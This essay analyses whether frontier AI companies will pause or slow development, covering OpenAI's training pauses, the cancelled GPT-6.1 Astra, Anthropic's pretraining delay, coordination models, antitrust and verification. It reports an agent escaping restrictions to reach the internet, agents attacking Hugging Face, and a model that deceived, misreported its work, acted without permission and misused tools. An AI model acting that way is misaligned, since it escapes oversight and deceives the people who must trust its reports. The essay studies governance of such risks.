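On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run evaded the company's restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI stopped that run, then all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. The pause was to last until OpenAI had confirmed the gap was closed and done further testing, and it ended on 1 October.

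This pause was slightly shorter than the one in August but covered more. ChatGPT and the service OpenAI sells to software developers ran normally throughout. The company considered the incident less serious than the earlier ones, but it decided never to restart the affected run and so lost whatever it had spent on it.

OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September, and news coverage focused on the failure. In *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, Kahn (2026) reported that the upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack had not been enough. OpenAI had caught this incident within minutes rather than weeks, but many readers will mainly have learned that its models had escaped again.

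On 28 September, with the pause still in force, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *消息称 OpenAI 取消发布 AI 模型 GPT‑6.1 Astra* ("OpenAI Reportedly Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra") (杨, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without the user's permission, and in some cases tried to use outside tools when this was unsafe.

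OpenAI gave up a good deal by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that people expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. The decision also came just before OpenAI's developer conference, where it usually presents new products. OpenAI still had other new models to sell, having launched GPT-6 Astra that month and two more models the week before. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

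No outside incident forced this decision, so it is better evidence of willingness to stop than either pause. However, both safety and commercial reasons favored cancelling the model. Customers who pay for an agent to work unsupervised don't want one that lies about whether it has finished, so a company with no concern for wider dangers might have cancelled it too. A harder test would be whether a company cancels a model that customers love when only its safety team is afraid of it.

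### Anthropic's delay in November

Anthropic made the longest of these delays, postponing the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. The delay did not affect models already on sale. Anthropic's chief executive announced it on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he repeated that stopping AI development would be "infeasible and undesirable", but argued for slowing down enough to develop AI safely.

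Amodei said the delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage saying that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic had decided the next generation needed a higher standard than it had yet reached. This is close to what Roon had asked for.

The loss of competitive lead is easier to estimate for this step than for the others. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead was three months, or 13 weeks, the six-week delay used up almost half of it. He put the lead over Chinese models at 6 to 12 months at most, and six weeks is 12% to 23% of that. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that Anthropic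 moved more than 100 technical staff to safety projects. These staff had been making models more capable, so moving them probably slowed frontier development more than the earlier transfer of product engineers did.

The announcement came 11 days after Anthropic's stock market debut. The debut followed the largest initial public offering on record, worth $81 billion, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Shareholders can now sell as soon as the company announces a delay, so later delays will show whether Heath was right to expect a strong market reaction to this kind of restraint.

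Some readers were impressed, including a commenter on StanislavKrym's post who pointed out that Anthropic was taking several other costly steps at the same time as the delay. Amodei hopes that good practice at Anthropic will pull other companies up to its standard, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even that standard "woefully inadequate". He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a short-term cost and sometimes does not.

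### The case that companies will stop alone

Both companies gave up training time, staff and computing power although their competitors had not promised to do the same. In August, OpenAI announced its pause four days after its closest competitor said it did not need one. OpenAI's decision is hard to reconcile with the view that the disadvantages of acting first will always prevent action.

The companies also came to rely less on harm that the public already knew about.

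| Step | Length | What the company acted on | Did the public already know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Two weeks; largest run on hold until 28 August | Hugging Face break-in, tests of Astra | Of the break-in, yes |
| Anthropic's summer pause | Several weeks | Unauthorised actions by its models in tests | Yes, from July |
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | An agent reaching the live internet | Not until 25 September |
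| Cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanent for that model | OpenAI's alignment tests | No |
| Anthropic's November delay | At least six weeks | A higher standard for the next model | There was no incident to know about |

Being caught does not explain the case of GPT-6.1 Astra or Anthropic's delay, though it could reasonably explain why OpenAI stopped in August.

Restraint may also have turned out to be less of a disadvantage than expected. Earlier in the year, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if its models' abilities far outstripped safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that this was partly because an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". By the end of the year, Anthropic had delayed a frontier model on its own.

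One possible reason for the change is that a reputation for safety helps with recruitment. Amodei writes that he asks new employees to tell the companies they rejected which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then become more interested in the same practices. He has an interest in saying so, but his account fits Freedman's view that OpenAI would have lost more researchers without a pause. If staff prefer to work for companies that show restraint, C in the decision rule is lower than an estimate based on revenue alone, and it can be lowest for the company that moves first.

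### The case that they stopped only while it was cheap

A sceptic can accept all of this and still expect the companies to carry on when stopping would do them serious harm. The pauses lasted weeks, and both companies kept selling their existing models throughout. OpenAI released a model it rated "Critical" less than a week after restarting its largest run.

A company's losses from a delay may jump if the delay lasts long enough for a competitor to overtake it. Suppose a company is 10 weeks ahead of its nearest competitor. It loses 1 unit for each week of delay, and another 30 if the competitor overtakes it and customers leave. It would lose 6 units from a six-week delay and 42 (12 + 30) from a 12-week delay. If fixing a dangerous fault would avert an expected loss of 20 units, the company will fix a fault that takes six weeks but ignore an equally dangerous one that takes 12. An outsider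 who sees the six-week delay learns only that the company was willing to lose 6 units. On this reading, the steps of 2026 show that companies will give up a little, but not whether they would give up more.

The companies also decided for themselves when they had done enough. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decision. METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that study AI risk, investigated why the models had misbehaved in the Hugging Face incident and published their own report, but OpenAI itself decided when to restart its largest run.

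Anthropic's delay is also hard to check because only Anthropic knows how firm the November date was. Training runs can slip because chips arrive late or the data is not ready, and a company could describe such a slip as caution. There is no sign that Anthropic did this, and moving more than 100 people would be a large effort just to support a pretence. Even so, outsiders have to trust the company about what would otherwise have happened. Some of the work also serves Anthropic's own interests, since better security for its weights protects its most valuable property from theft.

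The most serious objection is that the public mood may explain why the companies in the table acted on private evidence in the autumn. By then, the Hugging Face incident had frightened customers, politicians and the companies' own staff. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to help slow development if needed, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Delaying a model looked responsible in November but might have looked timid in May. If the incident lowered C for everyone, companies may become less willing to stop as people forget it.

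The sceptic's reading also has a weakness, because almost any evidence can be made to fit it. Whenever a company stops, the sceptic can say that it must have had little to lose by stopping. A long and ruinous pause would contradict this reading, but no company has yet faced a situation where safety clearly required one. OpenAI found faults in August and believed it had fixed them within weeks. If it was right, staying closed for a year would have shown that it was sincere, but would not have made anyone much safer.

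### What would separate the two readings

The clearest evidence that an AI company will stop alone would be a company pausing because its own tests alarmed it, without a leak or incident forcing it to. The pause would last longer than the company's lead over its competitors. Even after a competitor released a better model and took some of its customers, the company would not restart until it had solved the problem. Nothing that happened in 2026 meets this description. The case of GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to a pause based on private evidence, and Anthropic's delay comes closest in length.

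Such a case would be much stronger evidence, as some invented probabilities illustrate. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be one that would stop even if it lost a lot by doing so or one that would stop only if it lost little. A short pause after an alarm is likely either way, say 90% for the first kind of company and 70% for the second. Seeing one should raise the observer's confidence that the company is the first kind from 50% to only about 56%. If a long pause while competitors gained had a 60% chance for the first kind and 5% for the second, seeing one should raise that confidence from 50% to about 92%.

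Evidence that a company saw an alarming result, understood it and carried on would be harder to find, because the company would have no reason to announce it. The five steps in the table are all cases where a company acted, and nobody outside the companies knows how many alarming results led to no action. Researchers would need each company's dated test results and a record of who saw them and what they decided. Evaluators who work inside the companies could collect this if they were free to publish it. They would also have to look for tests that a company chose not to run, since the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in were dangerous partly because the monitoring was not switched on.

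Employees who leave over safety are another source. They may describe warnings that the company ignored, but people who thought the company acted correctly are less likely to speak, and those who left have their own side of the disagreement to defend. Their accounts would be most useful if they named a particular result that an auditor could ask to see.

January will be a small test of whether Anthropic will stop alone. Amodei said the company would postpone pretraining again if necessary, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). If it starts on time, it may have met its new standard or lost patience, and outsiders will struggle to tell which unless it publishes the standard and the results. If a competitor releases a much stronger model over the winter and Anthropic still postpones, that would be better evidence that a company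 will stop alone than anything either company did in 2026.

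## Whether a group of companies or governments can act when none wants to go first

A company that will not stop alone might still stop if its competitors did too, and a government might accept limits that its rivals also accepted. Whether a group can act depends on how many of its members are needed. Any one company can raise an alarm, but each may leave it to another. Slowing the whole field takes every leading company, and each may keep going because it expects the others to.

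### When one mover is enough

Suppose several laboratories notice the same dangerous behaviour in their models. All of them would benefit if the government and the public knew, but the one that announces it may look careless or alarmist. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann named this problem the volunteer's dilemma in 1985. In his model, each of n members gains b if at least one of them acts, and anyone who acts loses a smaller amount, c.

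A member who acts gets b − c for certain. One who waits gets b, unless all the others wait too, in which case nobody gets anything. If everyone behaves alike, acting and waiting are equally good when the chance that all n − 1 others wait is c ÷ b. Each member therefore waits with probability (c ÷ b)^(1/(n − 1)), and the chance that nobody acts is:

**(c ÷ b)^(n/(n − 1))**

If the burden of acting is a fifth of the benefit each member gets when anyone acts, the chance that nobody acts is 4% with two members, 13% with five and 18% with twenty. The chance rises with group size because each member relies more on the others, but at this ratio it stays below 20% however large the group becomes.

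The formula assumes that everyone has the same amount to lose by speaking up and that members can't talk to each other. Real groups often do better, because some member has little to lose. Hugging Face was the victim of the July break-in, so it had less reason than OpenAI to keep quiet, and it went public first. Companies can also share the embarrassment by speaking together, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in December about weaknesses in cryptography.

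On 4 June 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. One company's willingness to go first is enough only if people believe the company is sincere. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing only days earlier, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. A warning that AI may soon build its own successors can both alarm the public and impress investors. The same warning from several rival companies should be more convincing, although they all gain if investors think AI is powerful.

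### When everyone has to move

Suppose four companies each gain 10 if they all slow down. A company that slows down while any other carries on loses 6, and a company that carries on gets 0. This is an assurance problem, because each company wants to slow down if it is sure enough that the others will.

If P is the chance that all three rivals pace, pacing is worthwhile when 10 × P is greater than 6 × (1 − P), or when P is above 37.5%. If the rivals decide independently, a company must be about 72% sure that each one will pace, because 0.72 × 0.72 × 0.72 is roughly 0.375. With the same payoffs, the confidence it needs in each rival rises quickly as the group grows.

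| Members | Raising an alarm: chance that nobody acts | Pacing: confidence needed in each rival |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 38% |
| 4 | 12% | 72% |
| 5 | 13% | 78% |
| 20 | 18% | 95% |

A company needs less confidence in its rivals if their decisions are linked. If the three rivals will either all pace or all carry on, it needs to be only 37.5% sure that they will pace. This is an argument for a single agreement that takes effect only once everyone has signed, because a company could then sign without the risk of pacing alone.

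However, signing does not guarantee compliance. In the example so far, a company gains nothing by carrying on while the others pace, but in reality it might take their customers. If taking them is worth 8, a company needs P to be above 75%, so it must be about 91% sure of each rival. If it is worth more than 10, the company does better by carrying on even when it is certain that the others will pace. The assurance problem then becomes a prisoner's dilemma, which more trust cannot solve.

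Enforcement can get companies to slow down even when they don't trust each other. Suppose carrying on while the others slow down is worth 14 to a company, and a regulator fines any company that carries on. If the expected fine is above 4, a company that is certain its rivals will slow down will do so too, and if it is above 6, the company will slow down whatever it expects them to do. A regulator who catches half of the violators would therefore need a fine of more than 12 to make trust unnecessary.

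Axios describes the companies' position as "the classic prisoner's dilemma", but their own statements support that only in part. In *When AI builds itself*, the June document that contained its call, Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. A company with those preferences faces an assurance problem, because it would cooperate if it were confident that the others would. Anthropic also called the incentive to defect quietly "enormous", since a company that continued while others paused could inherit the lead, and that does fit a prisoner's dilemma. Both descriptions can be true if a company would honour an agreement when others could see what it was doing but might cheat when they couldn't. Trust between companies would then depend mostly on their ability to check on each other.

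### Anthropic's argument in June

Anthropic argued that one laboratory could pause immediately but would achieve much less than a group pausing together. A lone pause would change which developer was ahead but would not create the wider deliberation that is missing now. A slowdown that only let the least careful developers catch up could leave everyone less safe.

Anthropic thinks a pause would achieve something only if several well-funded laboratories at or near the frontier, in more than one country, stopped under the same conditions. Each would need a way to confirm that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree in advance on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

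This argument is reasonable for long pauses, but it applies less to a pause shorter than the company's lead, such as Anthropic's own delay in November.

The AI researcher Jeremy Howard thought the leading company could do much more by itself. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Howard proposed that the laboratory with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else has access to it. He argued that the frontier would then, by definition, stay where it was. If he were right, one company could control the pace of AI development alone, and doing so would be no harder than raising an alarm.

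But a competitor with access to the best model could use it to build a better one and take the lead. The frontier would stop advancing only if each new leader accepted the same restriction, so the current leader still needs assurance about the others. Howard would rather open up self-improving AI to everyone than slow it down, so he was testing Anthropic's consistency more than offering a plan.

### What the employees and the legislators asked for

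In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published on 28 July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They explain that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

The employees do not ask any company to slow down now, and they propose no limit, date or treaty. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said that they don't want a pause but want to be able to have one later, with a third party's support (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). This makes the statement easy to sign, so it is weak evidence of what the signatories would give up.

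The statement may still help with the assurance problem. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. For a belief to be common knowledge, people must also know that others share it. Four chief executives might each privately want to pace development if the others would, but carry on because none knows what the others want. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and each of them can see the other names. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company also helped shape the wording.

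Schulman wanted the laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. On 3 September, five state legislators who had led the passage of frontier AI laws in New York, Illinois and California asked them for the same thing. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on all frontier laboratories to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. The laboratories would negotiate it jointly, and third parties could verify it independently. The legislators did not regard the framework as a substitute for legislation, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

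The legislators asked for more than the employees did. They wanted companies to negotiate an agreement at once rather than wait for Washington, but left them to work out how much to slow down, who would check, and what would happen to a company that cheated. In the example with the fine, those details determine whether any company slows down.

### Amodei's three steps

Later in September, the head of Anthropic proposed his own plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued for slowing down because AI was speeding up its own development and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned group of models might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought an extra year or two to work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

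The plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

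Of the three steps, Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators. It could do this alone without much risk because a company that admits evaluators can keep training at full speed, while the other two steps need partners.

Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI all supported the plan within days. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* shows how much their support varied. Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators with employee-like access. Hassabis said "the direction is correct" but that parts of the proposal needed another look. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, favoured independent evaluators but warned against letting "a handful of entities" control AI.

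At the end of the month, however, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI). The accord recommends four layers of control: monitoring of models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, but the accord creates no new legal requirements.

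| Proposal | What companies or governments agreed to | What they only supported or requested |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for pacing | Nothing binding | Employees asked the US government to help develop them |
| Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework | Nothing binding | Legislators asked companies to negotiate it |
| Evaluators inside companies | Anthropic committed itself; OpenAI promised to follow | Nadella supported independent evaluators |
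| White House Accord | Six companies accepted voluntary controls and regular meetings | Possible laws later |
| Limits on the pace of progress | Nothing binding | Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed the overall plan |
| Coordination with China | Both governments agreed to talks and a channel for reporting incidents | Limits that both countries could verify |

Nothing in the middle column limits how fast a company can train its next model. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding". A moral obligation can help companies that already want to limit their pace, but it carries no fine to deter one that would gain by cheating.

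The endorsements had some value, because a chief executive who has publicly praised pacing will find it harder to condemn a competitor for proposing an agreement, and investors have had some notice. But it is easy to support a plan whose difficult parts depend on other people. By 1 December, Amodei had also proposed legislation, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described the reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

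### Competition law

Even companies that trusted each other might hesitate to agree on limits, because American law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement among competitors to produce less is a standard example, and an agreement to delay better models would look similar. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

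Good intentions might not be a sufficient defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had stopped its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the Court replied that a defence could not rest on the claim that competition itself was harmful. AI companies could argue that their case is different because they would be agreeing on safety tests rather than prices, but no company would want to risk losing that argument in court.

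The risk depends on the kind of agreement. Each company can decide on its own to pause. Sharing test methods or giving the same evaluators access would probably cause little trouble, but agreeing on release dates or the size of training runs would cause a great deal. The regular meetings under the White House accord are therefore safer for discussing standards than the pace of development.

Congress could exempt a pacing agreement from antitrust law, and the Defense Production Act may already offer a narrower route. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, and companies that follow them have a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to increase the supply of medical goods, but using it to hold back a product would stretch the law considerably.

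Antitrust enforcers also have good reason to be suspicious of such an agreement. The largest companies could use a limit on progress to protect their lead, and smaller ones would find the safety requirements harder to afford. Chen (2026) reports in *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* that 26 state attorneys general urged Congress to legislate on AI safety without shielding the leading companies from competition. State attorneys general can bring antitrust cases themselves, so White House support would not remove the risk of a lawsuit. An agreement would be easier to defend if it restricted only the most powerful models and someone other than the companies decided when it ended.

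### Checking that the others have slowed down

Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites, as proof that rivals can verify an agreement. But it thinks an AI agreement would be much harder to verify than a nuclear one, partly because training runs are easier to hide than missile silos. Arrangements like the treaty's also took decades to build, and Anthropic does not think there is that much time.

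If a company promised to slow its training, outsiders would also struggle to check this by measuring the heat from its data centres. The company would go on serving its customers, so the data centres would still use a lot of electricity.

Someone inside the company could learn more, which is why Amodei regards the evaluators as the key to verifying any promise to pace. Even imperfect evaluators could be enough. Suppose a company is 60% sure that each of its three rivals is pacing, but needs to be 72% sure, as in the original example. An evaluator inside each rival then reports finding no cheating. If evaluators catch 80% of cheats and never accuse an honest company, the first company should now be about 88% sure of each rival. Catching 42% of cheats would be just enough to bring it to 72%.

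Outside evaluators can reassure a company's rivals only if they can tell those rivals what they find. An evaluator who reports only to the company's board may make that company safer, but gives its rivals no assurance. The outside auditors in the White House accord report to a board committee. Amodei's evaluators come closer to providing this assurance, since their role includes checking whether a company keeps its commitments. In November Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with them. A company that goes first in this way makes itself easier for the other three to trust, though that alone does not solve the assurance problem.

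### Fear of China

Many people in American companies and government fear that slowing down would hand the lead to China. If the four companies in the example were certain that they would all pace, but also needed a Chinese developer to pace and thought this only 30% likely, P would be 30%. That is below 37.5%, so none of them should pace.

If the American lead is 6 to 12 months, as Amodei estimates, the four companies could slow down for a few months without the Chinese developer overtaking them. A longer slowdown would need China to take part. Companies in democratic countries could therefore start while governments negotiated, provided they could agree on how long to wait for a deal.

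China's first public reaction was discouraging. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, called the American warnings "fearmongering", and White reports that China had no plans to slow down. Anthropic's other positions are part of the problem. It wrote in *2028* that democracies must lead in AI, and Amodei wants to maintain export controls while seeking China's cooperation. Export controls may lengthen the American lead and so give American companies more time to pace alone, but they also give Chinese officials a reason to see pacing as a way to keep China behind.

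Less than two weeks later, the two governments nevertheless reached a limited agreement. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), they would hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Reporting incidents is easier than agreeing to slow down. If a model escapes and spreads across borders, either government can warn the other with a single report, without slowing its own AI development. But a government might still prefer to hide an embarrassing incident, so the channel also depends on governments choosing to report.

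The agreement committed neither president to anything further. A week after the summit, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had turned down calls for closer cooperation. Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) reported that Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity, while Xi took the more measured view that it must develop under human control. The talks continued anyway, and in November the Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the dialogue had begun.

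Trump also has a domestic reason to avoid limits. Axios estimates that roughly 40% of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI. A government that imposed a slowdown would risk being blamed for a crash.

### Differences among allies

A coalition of democracies would not have to trust China at the start. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes an earlier version of the idea, in which like-minded democracies cooperate and use supply chains and export controls against autocracies. But allies have their own reasons to be wary. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that in June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including citizens of allied countries, from its two newest frontier models. Anthropic restored access after several weeks.

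In September Anthropic decided not to submit its Mythos 5.1 model to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing. The institute is one of the few government bodies that can examine such models, so Britain is an obvious partner for verifying them. A government that cannot test a model, and whose citizens may suddenly lose access to it, would have to rely mainly on trust if it joined a coalition.

The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* objects that risks on the scale Amodei describes would affect countries outside any such coalition. It recommends a United Nations process on verification, with the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks playing a central role in setting standards. A larger group usually makes assurance harder, as the table of group sizes shows, but not every country that has a say would have to slow down. Only companies at the frontier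 have to do that, and very few countries have any. Other countries could help set standards and supply inspectors whom both Washington and Beijing might accept, though agreeing on those inspectors could take years.

### A step that would show a coalition can act

If two or more competing companies held back comparable training runs at the same time under one written agreement, that would be better evidence that companies can act together than more signatures on general statements, which would add little. Each company would promise not to start until outside evaluators, reporting to all of them, had confirmed that every company met the same standard. The evidence would be stronger still if one company was ready first and waited, because it would be giving up a lead.

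Anthropic has postponed its next pretraining run until January, which gives its competitors an opportunity to try acting together. OpenAI or Google DeepMind could offer to hold a similar run until the same evaluators had approved both runs, if the government first confirmed that it would not treat the arrangement as an illegal restraint of trade. It would already be informative if the United States or China took the smaller step of using the new channel to report an incident that it could have kept secret. To show that they could also slow down together, each government would have to admit jointly chosen inspectors to a data centre and then delay a training run while the other did the same.

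## Whether decisions made in advance make action more likely

Competitors who wait for an alarm before discussing how to slow down will have to negotiate while each fears losing its lead. They could settle much of the plan beforehand. The argument for doing so comes from research on why governments ignored warnings of civil wars and massacres.

Alexander George, a political scientist, and Jane Holl, who directed the Carnegie Commission on Preventing Deadly Conflict, observed in *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy* (1997) that taking a warning seriously carries a penalty, because leaders must then decide what to do about it. Every option may be expensive or unpopular, so leaders are tempted to ask for more evidence and put off the decision.

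George and Holl therefore wanted warnings to come with possible responses. A leader who hears only that a massacre is likely may see a choice between sending troops and doing nothing. If advisers also offer a small step, such as sending an envoy, the leader can take that step even if the evidence is fairly weak. In the decision rule, a lower C means a lower p is enough.

In the later paper *Is Prevention the Answer?*, Call and Campbell also argue that decision-makers tend to avoid difficult decisions until a crisis forces them to act, and that preventive steps are hard to sell to voters. Deciding on a response in advance is itself a preventive step, so leaders can postpone that too. But planning is easier than acting, because nobody has to give anything up yet.

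A public promise can also force a decision. In September 1962 President Kennedy warned that the United States would not accept offensive Soviet missiles in Cuba. On the first day of the crisis, in October, he told his advisers that he should have said in September that America didn't care. Because he had said the opposite, he thought doing nothing would increase the danger. His promise made action more likely, but it also pushed him into a confrontation he was no longer sure he wanted. A promise to attack a rival's AI project at some threshold could likewise make an attack more likely and push a government into a conflict it was no longer sure it wanted. The attacker would still have to show that the threat was imminent, under the test that lawyers derive from the *Caroline* case.

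### Four disasters and the treaties that followed

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released very little radiation, though about 140,000 people fled. American regulators tightened their rules on operator training and emergency planning, and the industry set up its own body to inspect plants. Other governments studied the accident, but it led to no treaty.

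The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. Soviet authorities admitted nothing until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. By the end of September, governments had adopted two conventions. One requires states to notify other countries that a nuclear accident could affect, and the other arranges emergency assistance.

Three Mile Island had exposed faults that the United States could fix alone, but Chernobyl spread fallout across Europe and showed that no general treaty obliged a state to warn its neighbours. The Soviet Union and the Western powers already belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which employed both nuclear experts and lawyers who could draft treaties. The agency had also published voluntary guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985, so the negotiators could build on existing texts.

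Comparing these accidents with the ozone hole and COVID-19 suggests five conditions that help a disaster lead to an international agreement.

| Condition | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Ozone hole | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trusted institution already exists | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The cause is clear | Yes | Yes | Strongly suspected | Disputed |
| Harm crosses borders | Hardly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
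| Governments' interests favour cooperation | Little need for it | Yes | Yes | Only partly |
| A solution is ready | Yes, but a domestic one | Yes | Yes | Only partly |
| Result | No treaty | Two conventions in five months | Montreal Protocol in about two years | Agreement in 2025, without the United States |

Preparation helped most with ozone. In 1974, two chemists predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer. Governments adopted a framework convention in March 1985, two months before British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, was working on substitutes it could sell. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 began with partial cuts and scheduled regular reviews of the science, so governments had decided in advance to reconsider the limits as evidence arrived. In 1990 they agreed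 to phase out CFCs completely. Governments had signed the protocol before scientists proved that CFCs caused the hole, so a clear cause helps but is not essential.

COVID-19 shows that having an institution in place is not enough to ensure strong action. The World Health Organization had decades of experience, but its members took from December 2021 to May 2025 to agree on a pandemic treaty. The treaty has no direct means of enforcement, and members left its rules on sharing pathogens for later. Governments also agreed only on a non-binding plan after the Fukushima accident of 2011, even though the IAEA already existed and the accident had the same official severity rating as Chernobyl.

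Four cases cannot establish which conditions matter most, and saying that governments cooperated because their interests favoured it comes close to restating the result. The Chernobyl conventions also required very little. No government had to close a reactor, and a treaty on the safety of nuclear plants followed only in 1994. The cases are therefore stronger evidence for preparing rules for reporting AI incidents than for expecting a disaster to produce limits on AI development. The planned channel between the United States and China for reporting incidents is a start, but AI still has no body like the IAEA that could draft stricter rules within months.

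### What a promise adds

A company can make a trigger commitment without waiting for a treaty. Let B be what it loses by breaking the promise, such as the trust of its staff or a legal penalty. Once the trigger has fired, acting is the cheaper course when:

**p × e × L + B > C**

With the earlier figures (L = 100, e = 0.5 and C = 20), the threshold without a promise is 40%. If breaking a promise would cost the company 8, the threshold falls to 24%.

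| Situation | Probability at which the company acts |
|---|---|
| No promise | 40% |
| Promise; breaking it costs 8 | 24% |
| Promise that the company can rewrite at a cost of 2 | 36% |
| Rivals carry on, raising C to 35; promise still applies | 54% |
| Rivals carry on, raising C to 35; a clause releases the company | 70% |

A promise that a company can easily rewrite is worth little more than no promise. A clause that releases the company if its rivals carry on removes the promise just when stopping would put the company at the greatest disadvantage.

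### The companies' thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own policy, including the "Critical" rating that OpenAI gave Astra. Its separate *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. This second framework defines three tiers for each of several dangerous capabilities. In the top tier for cyberattacks, for example, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. In the top tier for biology, a model can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. In the top tier for loss of control, a model is stealthy enough that monitoring cannot reliably show whether it is evading human control.

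OpenAI promises not to deploy a model until the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable. It has also treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence, which is a cautious way to decide when extra safeguards are necessary. Its process for deciding whether the safeguards are good enough is looser. OpenAI makes a "holistic judgment" about thresholds and decides for itself what risk is acceptable, with recommendations from its Safety Advisory Group, so an outsider who disagreed would have difficulty showing that the company had broken its promise.

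Anthropic set a firmer trigger in 2023, when it pledged to pause. Under the 2024 version of its policy, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" made the final decisions. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026, according to Axios.

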